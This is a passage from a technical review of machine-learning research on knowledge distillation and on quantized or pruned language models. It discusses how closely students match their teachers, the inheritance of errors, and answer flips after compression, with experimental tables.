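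A more plausible cause is too little data. Two networks can match on every training image and still differ elsewhere, so the student may need the teacher's outputs on more images before only one function fits them all. Stanton and colleagues call this the identifiability problem. They tested it with a teacher of five ResNet-56 networks by changing the images on which the student learned:

- The baseline was the teacher's own training procedure, which flips images left to right and shifts them slightly.
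- Conventional alterations were rotation by up to 20 degrees, vertical flips, changes of color, and all three combined.
- Mixup blends two photographs into one, and the student has to match the teacher's output on the blend.
- The remaining options added synthetic images, random noise, or photographs of house numbers.

At τ = 1, the baseline student agreed with the teacher on about 78% of the test images. Raising the temperature to 4 increased agreement to 84.5% without adding images. The best procedure, mixup at τ = 4, reached 86%. Using noise or images of house numbers made the results worse on every measure. A shortage of images is probably not the main obstacle, since changing the temperature helped much more than adding many new images.

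In the control, students distilled from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the five-network teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Those students would therefore have reached most of that 84.5% or 86% agreement without being distilled from this teacher.

The procedures that produced the most accurate students did not produce the ones that matched their teachers most closely. But the student that agreed most often with its teacher was always the best calibrated, meaning its confidence came closest to how often it was right.

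The students may have failed to match their teachers because of which images they were trained on, rather than how many. Training pushes a teacher's predictions on its own training images towards the correct labels. The teacher makes more mistakes and is less certain on new images, and a student trained only on the old ones has little chance to learn this behaviour. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained a teacher on one half. They distilled one student on that half, another on the unused half, and a third on both.

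As expected, the student distilled on the unused half agreed with the teacher more than the student distilled on the teacher's own half, but it was less accurate. Distilling on both halves combined the higher agreement with the higher accuracy. However, the best agreement was only about 85%, no better than with mixup, and the researchers concluded that reusing the teacher's training data did not explain the low agreement either.

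These experiments are evidence against a lack of data being the only cause, but they do not rule it out. The LeNet-5 student had up to 700,000 real images for a much easier task. The ResNet-56 students had at most 50,000 real photographs, and the rest of their images were altered, blended or synthetic. It is still unknown whether several million real photographs would produce a close copy.

### Agreement on the student's own training data

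The figures so far come from test images. Stanton and colleagues also checked whether the students matched their teachers on the images used for distillation, where more data lowered agreement instead of raising it. With the baseline procedure, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on almost all of these images. Adding 50,000 synthetic images reduced agreement in self-distillation to 95%. Agreement was between 80% and 90% with rotation, vertical flips or color changes, and 60% with all three combined.

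They concluded that the problem lies in optimization, the search for good weights. A perfect set of weights exists, but training does not find it. More varied images help specify the function that the student should learn but make it harder to fit. Combining the alterations had both effects: agreement on the training images was the lowest, but test agreement was higher than under some procedures where the student fitted its training images better.

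The baseline student could have reached almost perfect agreement with its teacher on the CIFAR-100 training images without copying it, because ResNet-56 classifies nearly all of them correctly and any student that does the same will agree with it. The two networks may still give quite different probabilities to the other 99 classes. But this agreement rules out a failure to match the teacher's top-1 predictions in training as the reason the student disagreed with it on more than a quarter of the test images.

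### Starting closer to the teacher

To study optimization on its own, Stanton and colleagues switched to ResNet-20, a smaller network that cannot fully fit CIFAR-100. Its students failed to match their teachers in training even with the baseline procedure. They also replaced the batch normalization layers, which guaranteed that networks with identical weights gave identical outputs. Batch normalization stores running averages of the data it has processed, and these can differ between networks with the same weights.

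After 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs it agreed on 83.3%, but only about 2 points of that gain came after epoch 1,000. At that rate, the student would need over 30,000 more epochs to match its teacher on all of them. Adam, a different optimization method, gave lower agreement than the standard one.

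The 300-epoch run used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and the longer runs did not. With weight decay, a student has to trade off matching its teacher against keeping its weights small, so a perfect copy may no longer be the best solution. Some of the 4-point gain between 300 and 5,000 epochs may therefore come from dropping weight decay rather than from training longer.

In the next experiment, they started the student part of the way towards a known solution:

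starting weights = λ × (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

With λ = 0, the procedure is ordinary distillation, and with λ = 1, the student starts as a copy of the trained teacher. Training then proceeded as before. When λ was 0.25 or less, the student converged to weights that still gave different predictions from the teacher's on many images. At λ = 0.375, agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%, and it stayed there for higher values.

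Training from a random start settles on weights where small changes no longer reduce the loss, even though other weights would give a lower one. The student reaches the teacher's solution only if it starts near enough to the teacher's weights. This result is the strongest evidence for the optimization explanation, because only the starting point differed between runs, while the network, loss and images stayed the same. Starting near the teacher is not a practical remedy, since anyone who has the teacher's final weights and an identical student can copy them.

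A more realistic way to help the student would be to start it from the teacher's initial weights. In ten trials, students that started this way had internal activations slightly more similar to their teachers', but they agreed with their teachers on 77.1% of the test images, compared with 77.2% for students with random initial weights.

Sharing initial weights did reduce churn in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, but their runs used the same training recipe and labels. Stanton and colleagues trained teacher and student on different targets, with different batch sizes and learning rates, and these differences may have driven the weights apart early in training.

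### The case for patience

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues at Google (2021) argued in *Knowledge distillation* that distillation works very well if it is done properly. They treated it as matching two functions and concluded that the teacher and student should process exactly the same version of each image, including the same random crop. They also recommended using mixup to create blended images on which to compare the two, and training for far longer than usual.

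The main teacher was a 152-layer network that needs about ten times as much computation as the student, a ResNet-50. A common shortcut is to compute the teacher's output once per image and reuse it while the student trains on different crops of that image. With this shortcut, the student's ImageNet accuracy peaked at 78.1% and then declined. With the full method, it reached 82.3% after 9,600 epochs, close to the teacher's 83.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on labels reached at most 78.2%.

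The table shows accuracy for a short and a long run on each of the five datasets. The last column gives the largest share of test images on which the final student and its teacher could disagree, calculated from the error rates.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, short run | Student, longest run | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 97.8% | 77.5% (1,000 epochs) | 96.9% (1,000,000 epochs) | up to 5.3% |
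| Pets | 91.0% | 82.8% (300) | 91.1% (30,000) | up to 17.9% |
| Food | 86.2% | 83.3% (100) | 87.2% (3,000) | up to 26.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 74.2% | 68.3% (100) | 74.3% (3,000) | up to 51.5% |
| ImageNet | 83.0% | 80.3% (300) | 82.3% (9,600) | up to 34.7% |

Beyer and colleagues write that the student eventually matches the teacher, but they measured only accuracy. On Flowers, both networks are nearly perfect, so their predictions must agree fairly closely. On the other datasets, matching accuracy guarantees much less agreement. On Food, the student was about one point more accurate than its teacher, so the two networks cannot have computed the same function.

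The two groups largely agree on how to train students. Stanton and colleagues also gave teacher and student the same images and tried mixup and longer training. They too found that this improved accuracy, but the students' predictions still fell well short of fully matching their teachers'. Both groups found that a close fit in training can be a poor guide to performance on new images. On Flowers, the students with precomputed targets reached a much lower distillation loss than the others but were less accurate on new images.

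Both papers also describe optimization as difficult. Beyer and colleagues found that Shampoo, a more elaborate optimization method than Adam, needed 1,200 epochs to reach the accuracy that Adam reached in 4,800. Starting from a ResNet-50 already trained on a large image collection raised accuracy by more than 2 points in short runs, but gave slightly lower accuracy than a random start in the longest.

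The two papers differ on what long training can achieve, and neither settles the question. Stanton and colleagues' longest run passed about 250 million images through the student (5,000 epochs of 50,000 images), without mixup. Beyer and colleagues' longest ImageNet run used about 12 billion, with mixup. A run that long might produce a student that agrees with its teacher much more closely, or one that only matches its accuracy. Counting the images on which student and teacher gave the same answer would have been enough to find out.

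### How far the optimization diagnosis reaches

The evidence that training misses an available solution is convincing for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. Agreement was about 79% on the training images and 77% on the test images, so nearly all of the disagreement was already present in training. For ResNet-56 in self-distillation with the baseline procedure, agreement was almost perfect on the training images but about 72.5% on the test images. That student's problem is mainly generalizing to new images, which is closer to the data explanation that Stanton and colleagues played down. They acknowledge that identifiability can be an issue, but argue that a student must match its teacher in training before it can match it everywhere.

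The published agreement figures for ImageNet and IMDB cover only test data. They show that students copy their teachers imperfectly on these datasets as well as on CIFAR-100, but not whether optimization is the cause on ImageNet and IMDB. The IMDB networks were very small by current standards, with two layers, and processed at most 100 words or word pieces of a review.

Stanton and colleagues left language modelling to future work, along with methods that train the student on the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs. Later work suggests that findings on images may not carry over to language models. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that distilled image networks developed internal features more like their teacher's than networks trained on labels did, especially with little data. In language models, the features were often less like the teacher's with distillation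 than without it.

The benefit of long distillation may not carry over to language models either. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a language model distilled on a very large amount of text from the best possible teacher performs the same as one trained in the ordinary way on the same amount. With any other teacher, ordinary training does better. On ImageNet, by contrast, long distillation beat training on labels by about 4 points. Both comparisons are of performance, not agreement with the teacher.

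*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured fidelity in language models by comparing the text that students and teachers wrote when solving problems. Distillation improved the students' performance, but their reasoning was often very different from the teacher's, and the correlation between agreement and performance was weak and not statistically significant. Two models can word the same argument differently, so low text similarity is weaker evidence that a student failed to copy its teacher than a changed answer on a multiple-choice question would be.

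## Whether a student's departures from its teacher help or harm, 2021 to 2026

A distilled student whose answers differ from its teacher's is sometimes more accurate than the teacher. Random differences would make it less accurate. If a teacher classifies 75% of images correctly among a hundred classes, and a student replaces a random tenth of the teacher's answers with other answers picked at random, the student's accuracy is about 67.5%, because three quarters of the replaced answers were right and a random replacement for a wrong answer is almost never right. A student that beats its teacher must therefore differ from it in some regular way. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern input by input in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, whereas earlier work had only averaged over all inputs.

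### Exaggerated confidence

For every input, they recorded the probabilities that the teacher and the student each gave to the teacher's top-1 prediction. They converted each probability u to log(u / (1 − u)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and plotted the student's value against the teacher's. If a student had copied its teacher perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal.

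On images, the students were usually even less confident than their teachers where the teachers had low confidence. This happened on test images in all 18 setups, which covered four datasets and students with either the same architecture as the teacher or a different one, though the effect was faint in some. The researchers measured it by fitting a straight line to the quarter of inputs with the lowest teacher confidence. A slope above 1 means that a drop in the teacher's confidence goes with a larger drop in the student's. The slopes ran from 1.03 to 1.60 on test images and exceeded 1 in 13 of the 18 setups on training images. The exceptions were three setups on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100 with a MobileNet student, a compact image network. In four of these five, the students were also less confident than their teachers where the teachers were very sure, whereas exaggeration would have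 made them more confident there.

The pattern is less consistent on text, where Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four classification tasks. When the teacher had low confidence, students were sometimes more confident than the teacher and sometimes less. When the teacher had high confidence, students were often even more confident, but the slope for the most confident quarter exceeded 1 on test data in only 7 of 12 setups. In four setups with a student smaller than its teacher, the researchers found no clear pattern.

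Part of the effect on test images may come from plotting the probability of the teacher's top answer. When several answers are close, which one the teacher ranks first depends partly on chance in its training run, and any other network would on average give that answer a lower probability. A second network trained on the labels, which the plots don't include, might therefore also fall below the diagonal. One of the paper's own checks supports this explanation. When the researchers plotted the probability of the correct label instead, the effect on test images became much weaker and in several setups disappeared. The objection hardly applies to training images, where the teacher's answer is nearly always the correct label, so the pattern there is better evidence that distillation itself lowers confidence.

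Nagarajan and colleagues also sorted the test points by which network was right. The inputs on which the student was less confident than its teacher were roughly those on which at least one of the two was wrong. These inputs therefore include the student's corrections of its teacher (b in the notation of the first section) as well as its new mistakes (c). Some overlap is inevitable, because a student that prefers another answer must give the teacher's answer less than half the probability. The researchers suspect that many of these inputs resemble several classes at once.

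### The eigenvalue argument

To explain the pattern, they analyzed linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of the input's features and the problem can be solved exactly. The inputs in a dataset vary a lot in some directions and little in others. In a table of houses, for example, floor area and number of rooms mostly rise together, so the houses vary a lot along that combined direction and much less in how many rooms they have for their size. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which is larger when the data vary more along that direction.

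Gradient descent, the standard training method, fits the strong directions first. Let m be the share of the pattern along one direction that the model has fitted so far. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, m grows in proportion to λ and to what is still missing:

dm/dt = λ(1 − m), which gives m = 1 − exp(−λt)

A teacher that stops at time T has fitted the share 1 − exp(−λT). Its student learns from the teacher's outputs, which contain only that share of the pattern, and after training for time s the student has fitted 1 − exp(−λs) of it. The student's share of the original pattern is therefore a product:

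student's share = (1 − exp(−λs)) × (1 − exp(−λT))

Take a strong direction with λ = 1 and a weak one with λ = 0.1, and train both models to time 3.

| | Strong direction (λ = 1) | Weak direction (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at time 3 | 0.950 | 0.259 |
| Student at time 3 | 0.903 | 0.067 |
| Teacher at time 2.33 | 0.903 | 0.208 |

Stopping the teacher early would not have produced this student, although the student has fitted less of both patterns than the finished teacher. At time 2.33 (last row), the teacher had fitted as much of the strong pattern as the student has, but three times as much of the weak one.

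Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this holds for any two directions with different eigenvalues. Write u = exp(−λs) and v = exp(−λT) for the strong direction, and let κ be the weak eigenvalue divided by the strong one, which lies between 0 and 1. When teacher and student have made equal progress on the strong direction, the teacher's share of the weak one is 1 − (u + v − uv)^κ and the student's is (1 − u^κ)(1 − v^κ). The teacher's lead is

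u^κ + v^κ − (uv)^κ − (u + v − uv)^κ

The numbers u and v have the same sum as uv and u + v − uv but are closer together. Because x^κ rises more slowly as x grows, the closer two numbers with a given sum are, the larger the sum of their κ-th powers. The lead is therefore always positive.

The proof depends on stopping training early, because a linear student that trains for long enough reproduces its teacher's outputs exactly. Deep networks do not follow the linear model's equations, so the researchers also tracked the first-layer weights of three small models, the largest a three-layer image network trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 pictures. In nearly all the pairs of directions they picked at random, the student favored the stronger direction more than its teacher had. They also trained a ResNet-56 student on CIFAR-100 for 2.3 times as long as usual, and it still had lower confidence than its teacher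 on the uncertain images. In a linear model, that gap should close. They allow that the student may have needed far more time, or may have settled on weights that training could no longer improve. The second possibility is close to the optimization explanation from 2021.

### When weak patterns are noise and when they are signal

Fitting less of the weak direction helps the student if that direction contains only chance patterns in the training labels. In that case, a share of 0.067 is better than 0.208. But the student loses useful information if the direction contains the detail that separates two similar species of crab.

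Wrong labels are the clearest example of noise. In a test on handwritten digits with a quarter of the labels scrambled, Nagarajan and colleagues removed the weights along the weakest directions of a trained model. Its accuracy on the mislabelled digits fell quickly, while its accuracy on the others held up even with only about 20 directions left. They then gave wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images and trained a ResNet-56 on them as the teacher. The teacher fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and reached 69.8% accuracy on the test images. A self-distilled student fitted 95.6% of the labels and reached 72.7%. The mislabelled images were the ones on which the teacher had low confidence and the student even lower. Distillation raised test accuracy by 2.9 points here, but it also raised it by 2.0 points with the original labels, so fitting fewer of the wrong labels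 can explain only part of the gain.

Distillation can harm a student when the teacher has not yet learned its training data. The researchers trained one ResNet-56 teacher that fitted all of CIFAR-100 and another that fitted only half of it, then distilled a student from each on the whole set. The fully trained teacher helped its student, while the other teacher hurt its own. Switching to the correct labels partway through training helped the poorer teacher's student but harmed the better teacher's. In terms of the linear model, the poorer teacher had probably not fitted some directions that matter, and its student fitted even less of them. No fixed level of training error separates useful teachers from harmful ones. A teacher that misclassified 4% of its CIFAR-100 training images was still more useful than the labels alone, but on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, adding the labels already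 helped when the teacher's training error was 2%.

The accuracy figures do not show that departures generally help. In the six text setups where student and teacher had the same architecture, accuracy rose in one, stayed the same in one and fell in four. On ImageNet, a self-distilled ResNet-18 matched its teacher's accuracy of 69.35%. Nagarajan and colleagues claim only that the same effect can cause both the departures and the improvement, and they leave open how to predict when it will.

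### What a student takes from its teacher

One can also see what a teacher added by comparing its student with a network that never learned from that teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) does this for images, sound and text. The 2026 version, which covers 22 setups and over 4,000 trained models, concludes that where a teacher clearly influences its student, the student picks up the teacher's errors more than its correct answers.

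At temperature 1, which they use in most experiments, their students in effect train on a blend of the correct label and the teacher's probabilities, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, with α as the teacher's weight. They tried α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and compared the students with two controls:

- The data-order control has the same architecture and starting weights as the student but learns from the labels alone, with the training examples in a different order from the teacher's.
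- The uniform control trains on the same blend, except that every answer gets an equal probability in place of the teacher's. This is a form of label smoothing, a common way to keep a network from becoming overconfident.

For each teacher and each α, the researchers trained ten students and measured how far each was from the teacher in four ways, including disagreement in top-1 predictions. They count knowledge as transferred only if the students are significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of the four measures. With ten matched pairs, even a tiny difference is significant if it is always in the same direction. On TinyImageNet, for example, ResNet-50 students disagreed with their teacher on 15.1% of images, and the data-order control did on 15.3%. The researchers call such cases marginal.

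The 2021 study used students distilled from a different teacher as a control, and these often agreed with the main teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Mason-Williams and colleagues used no such control, so some of what they count as transfer may be an effect that any teacher of the same kind would have.

Transfer was marginal on TinyImageNet because the teacher had a training accuracy of 99.98%, so its outputs gave the student almost no information beyond the labels. When the researchers trained the teachers on randomly distorted images, training accuracy fell to 84%, test accuracy rose, and transfer became substantial. Transfer was also substantial with Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays and had a training accuracy of 72%.

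The table shows two of the setups at α = 0.9. In the first, teacher and student are both ResNet-50. In the second, the teacher is Nano-GPT and the student is Pico-GPT, which is half as wide.

| | TinyImageNet, distorted images | Shakespeare, Pico-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 63.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, data-order control | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy, student | 64.2% | 57.4% |
| Disagreement with teacher, data-order control | 19.6% | 25.2% |
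| Disagreement with teacher, student | 13.6% | 21.4% |
| Rise in agreement where the teacher is right | about 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Rise in agreement where the teacher is wrong | about 12 points | 6.3 points |

(The figure of 2.5 points is calculated from the others in its column. The rises are relative to the best control.)

### How much of the asymmetry is a lack of room

Where the teacher is right, the control already agrees with it most of the time, because it has learned the same correct answers from the labels, so agreement cannot rise much further. Where the teacher is wrong, the control often gives a different answer, which leaves far more disagreement to remove. Mason-Williams and colleagues call transfer asymmetric whenever agreement rises by a different number of percentage points in the two cases. By that definition, distillation would favor errors even if it removed the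 same fraction of the disagreement in both cases.

A rough calculation from the published figures shows that about 28% of the disagreement that distillation removed was on test characters that the teacher, Nano-GPT, got right. Nano-GPT is right on 57.3% of the characters, and agreement on these rose by 1.85 points (the unrounded figure), or 1.1% of all characters. It is wrong on the other 42.7%, where agreement rose by 6.32 points, or 2.7% of all characters. The TinyImageNet figures also give about 28%.

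Interpreting that number requires knowing how much disagreement there was initially. The churn figures from repeated training runs provide a rough estimate. For the three datasets with accuracies between 61% and 76%, between 21% and 31% of the disagreement between two runs was on images that the first run had got right. If distillation had removed the same fraction of disagreement on inputs the teacher got right as on those it got wrong, the expected share would lie in that range, which includes 28%. In these two setups, most or all of the asymmetry may therefore arise because there was less disagreement to remove on inputs the teacher got right. This is only an estimate, because the baseline comes from other datasets and from networks with different starting weights. Dividing each rise by the disagreement that the control left on the same inputs would settle the question.

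A similar argument may explain why the asymmetry grew with the student's size. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened a student from 10% to 100% of Nano-GPT's width, the rise in agreement on correct answers became about 2.4 times as large, and the rise in agreement on errors became more than 5 times as large. A very narrow student is wrong on many characters that its teacher gets right, so it has more room than a wide student to increase its agreement on correct answers.

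Lack of room does not explain what happened at higher temperatures.

| Temperature | Largest rise where the teacher is right | Largest rise where the teacher is wrong | Best student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 points | 6.32 points | 57.5% |
| 2 | 0.85 points | 3.80 points | 57.2% |
| 4 | 0.11 points | 2.20 points | 57.0% |

When Pico-GPT students were distilled at temperature 4, hardly any of the disagreement with the teacher that distillation removed was on characters the teacher got right. The expected share was far higher, at 21% to 31%, if distillation removed disagreement equally whether the teacher was right or wrong. The students therefore took on some of the teacher's errors but gained few of its correct predictions. With α = 0.9, their accuracy was 56.2%, almost one percentage point below that of the data-order control.

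Temperature also had the opposite effect in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-100, where raising it from 1 to 4 increased agreement. This is probably because the CIFAR-100 teachers had fitted their training labels almost perfectly, whereas Nano-GPT's outputs already differ from the labels at temperature 1.

### What copied errors cost

Copying an error lowers accuracy only if the student would otherwise have been right. At temperature 1, the Pico-GPT students shared their teacher's errors on an additional 2.7% of characters compared with the control, yet they were 0.3 percentage points more accurate. They gained 1.1 points by matching more of the teacher's correct answers, so they must have lost about 0.8 points on characters where the control had been right and the teacher wrong. Most of the copied errors, on the remaining 1.9% of characters, did not lower accuracy because the control had been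 wrong there too, with a different answer.

A student could still inherit a particular fault from its teacher without this being visible in its accuracy score. To show this, Mason-Williams and colleagues changed "the" to "tha" throughout a teacher's training text and counted the students' continuations of the letters "th".

| | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Data-order control | 106 | 665 |
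| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

(The control presumably writes "tha" as the start of words such as "that".)

The student picks up the fault so strongly at α = 0.9 because its training target blends the teacher's output with the label, and α is the teacher's weight. If the teacher gives "a" a probability of 90% where the label is "e", the target for "a" is 45% at α = 0.5 and 81% at α = 0.9. When α is below 0.5, the label outweighs even a completely confident wrong teacher. The experiment shows that a student can inherit a specific fault, but it isn't evidence that faults are copied more readily than improvements, because a planted improvement might have been copied just as readily.

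The uniform control also raises the question of whether the teacher's knowledge makes students more accurate. In self-distillation on images and sound, this control usually produced the most accurate models. With distorted TinyImageNet images, it reached 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled students. The teacher helped in other experiments. Nano-GPT students reached 58.3%, compared with 57.8% for their uniform control, and a ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for its control.

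Lanzillotta and colleagues tested label smoothing and found that it could not replace a teacher. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, whether the networks had all of the training data or a tenth of it. The gain from distillation was several times as large with all the data and much larger still with a tenth. Lanzillotta and colleagues chose a suitable temperature for each dataset, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly kept it at 1. Distillation at a temperature of 1 is a poor test of what a teacher can contribute, at least for the networks that had memorized their training images.

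### Fidelity and performance in two 2025 studies

If copying a teacher brings both knowledge and errors, closer copies may not perform better. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a strong link between accuracy gains and agreement with the teacher, while *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports a weak, statistically insignificant one for mathematical reasoning. These results may not conflict, because the two studies differ in almost every respect.

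| | Lanzillotta and colleagues | *Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox* |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Same architecture as the teacher | Pretrained Qwen and Llama language models, smaller than their teachers |
| What varied | The student's share of the training data | Model sizes, teachers and three methods of distillation |
| Fidelity | Top-1 agreement, relative to a student trained on labels | Top-1 agreement on final answers; separately, word overlap between the written solutions |
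| Performance | Gain over a student trained on labels | The student's own score |

The strong correlation is partly arithmetic. Students trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100 reached 35.4% accuracy with labels and 60.8% with distillation. The teacher, like other networks trained on labels with all the data, reaches about 74%. The formula for unrelated models in the first section gives an expected agreement with such a teacher of 26.5% for the weaker student and 45.4% for the stronger one. Anything that raised the student's accuracy by 25 points would therefore have raised expected agreement by 19 points, even if the student had copied nothing. The amount of data also affects both quantities. The correlation shows that the gains in accuracy and agreement grow together as data become scarce, but not that agreement causes the improvement.

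The weak correlation between students' accuracy and their agreement with their teachers is hard to interpret. When a problem has a numerical answer, two models that both get it right give the same answer, so more accurate students should agree more often with a good teacher. The study pooled students with different teachers, which could hide this connection because agreement depends on the teacher's accuracy too. The lack of statistical significance also does not show that there is no connection.

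A better test keeps the data, the teacher and the student's architecture fixed and changes only how strongly the student has to follow the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues did this by varying α. Each cell in the table gives the disagreement with the teacher, followed by the accuracy.

| Student (teacher's accuracy) | Data-order control | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distorted TinyImageNet (63.9%) | 19.6% / 64.0% | 18.8% / 64.3% | 15.4% / 64.4% | 13.6% / 64.2% |
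| Nano-GPT, Shakespeare (57.3%) | 24.6% / 57.4% | 23.6% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 58.3% | 18.2% / 58.1% |
| Pico-GPT, Shakespeare (57.3%) | 25.2% / 57.1% | 24.7% / 57.2% | 22.6% / 57.5% | 21.4% / 57.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (80.9%) | 26.4% / 68.0% | 25.6% / 68.7% | 23.9% / 70.0% | 23.5% / 70.3% |

In the first three rows, the teacher is about as accurate as the control. As α rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the students come several points closer to their teacher, but their accuracy changes by less than half a point. In the last row, the teacher is almost 13 points more accurate than the control, and students closer to the teacher are clearly more accurate. In these four setups, the benefit of matching the teacher depends on how much more accurate the teacher is than the control, not on whether the task involves images or text.

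Results for larger language models fit this pattern only in part. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports that distillation improved the mathematical performance of a Qwen student with half a billion parameters by 10.4%, but that of a student with 7 billion by only 0.2%. This is expected if the weakest students have the most to learn. But more accurate teachers did not produce better students, as the rank correlation between teacher and student performance in mathematics was −0.01. Whether the teacher had been trained on the task mattered much more, and distilling from a teacher without that training reduced a student's performance by up to 40%.

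## Flips in quantized and pruned language models, 2024 to 2026

A quantized or pruned model starts from the original's weights, unlike a distilled student, but can answer many questions differently from the original. Dutta and colleagues measured this in 2024 by comparing language models with their compressed copies, question by question.

### Six quantization schemes

The main tests cover the chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of Yi, with 6 and 34 billion. The seven tasks include MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and PIQA, a set of questions about which of two ways of doing an everyday task makes sense. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause any of the changes.

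The six schemes differ in what they round. GPTQ (at 8 and 4 bits) and AWQ (at 4 bits) round only the weights. SmoothQuant and the bitsandbytes software at 8 bits also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for each input. The sixth scheme is bitsandbytes at 4 bits. Each table cell gives the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points, followed by the flip rate.

| Scheme | Llama-2 7B (47.2% accurate) | Llama-2 70B (63.2% accurate) |
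|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 / 0.60% | −0.01 / 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 / 4.15% | −0.55 / 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 / 13.62% | −0.24 / 3.73% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 / 8.26% | −0.45 / 4.26% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 / 7.50% | −0.76 / 4.05% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 / 10.65% | −0.78 / 5.65% |

Dutta and colleagues summarize the accuracy changes on the seven tasks as 0 to 2%, with flip rates of up to 13.6%, but the highest flip rate came with an accuracy loss of 2.36 points. Models whose accuracy did not change are clearer examples. With bitsandbytes quantization, Yi 6B had 3.62% flips at the same MMLU accuracy (8-bit), and Llama-2 7B had 6.09% flips at the same PIQA accuracy (4-bit).

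With 8-bit GPTQ, the flip rate was usually below 1% and never above 1.42% for any of the five models on any of the seven tasks. The other two 8-bit schemes changed several times as many answers, presumably because they round the activations as well as the weights. Users therefore can't judge from the number of bits alone how closely a compressed model will follow the original.

With changes between wrong answers, which the flip counts leave out, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-2 70B changed 8.08% of its MMLU answers rather than 5.65%. (The paper's text sometimes gives the larger count as the flip rate, for instance where it puts this scheme's MMLU flips at 8 to 16%.)

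Flips were rarer in larger models and on easier tasks, and much more common when the model had to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-bit copy of Llama-2 70B chat scored 0.9 points higher than the original, yet 18.3% of its answers had flipped. A written solution consists of many tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model produces one at a time, and changing one token can change those that follow. If each token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a solution of 100 tokens would have an 18% chance of containing at least one change, though many such changes would not affect the final answer.

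Accuracy fell more in the newer models that the published version of the paper adds. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-3 8B lost 4.5 points on MMLU and 12.9 on GSM8K, with flip rates of 17.3% and 27.5%. An accuracy check would have caught those losses. The argument for counting flips depends on the many milder cases, such as the 8-bit copy of the same model, which lost 1.4 points on GSM8K while 14.6% of its answers flipped.

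### Removing layers and weights

Dutta and colleagues also pruned Llama-2 13B and tested it on MMLU. As they removed more layers from the end of the model, accuracy changed only modestly, but the flip rate rose almost linearly. With Wanda, a method that removes individual weights, flips rose steadily as the share of removed weights grew, while accuracy barely changed. SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns of the weight matrices, caused many flips even when it removed very little.

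A developer who removes layers until accuracy drops may have changed many of the model's answers before the drop. The experiments don't measure whether those changes matter in use. Dutta and colleagues examined that separately with a test of free-form replies.

Developers also check compressed language models by their perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next token in a text. Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity hides changes in the same way as accuracy, because a lower probability for one token can cancel a higher one for another. Their results suggest that perplexity hides less than accuracy does. On Wikipedia text, 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization raised the perplexity of Llama-2 13B from 4.57 to 4.72. This is a rise of 0.032 in its logarithm, close to the KL divergence of 0.03 between the original and quantized models.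 With 4-bit GPTQ, the logarithm rose by 0.024 and the KL divergence was 0.02.

The rise in log perplexity after compression should be close to the average KL divergence of the compressed model from the original. The two are equal if the original's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Even a 3% rise in perplexity therefore reflects changed predictions, whose effects do not cancel out as gains and losses in accuracy do.

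### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Compression corrects almost as many answers as it makes wrong, which is surprising for two reasons. Most models in these tests were right more often than wrong, so they had more right answers to lose. Also, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it.

Llama-2 70B got 63.17% of the MMLU questions right. Its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy scored 0.78 points lower, and 5.65% of the answers flipped. In the notation of the first section, c − b = 0.78 and c + b = 5.65, so 3.2% of the answers went from right to wrong (c) and 2.4% went from wrong to right (b).

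| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Chance that the answer changed | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Changed answers, as a share of all questions | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Of these, now right | none | 2.4% |

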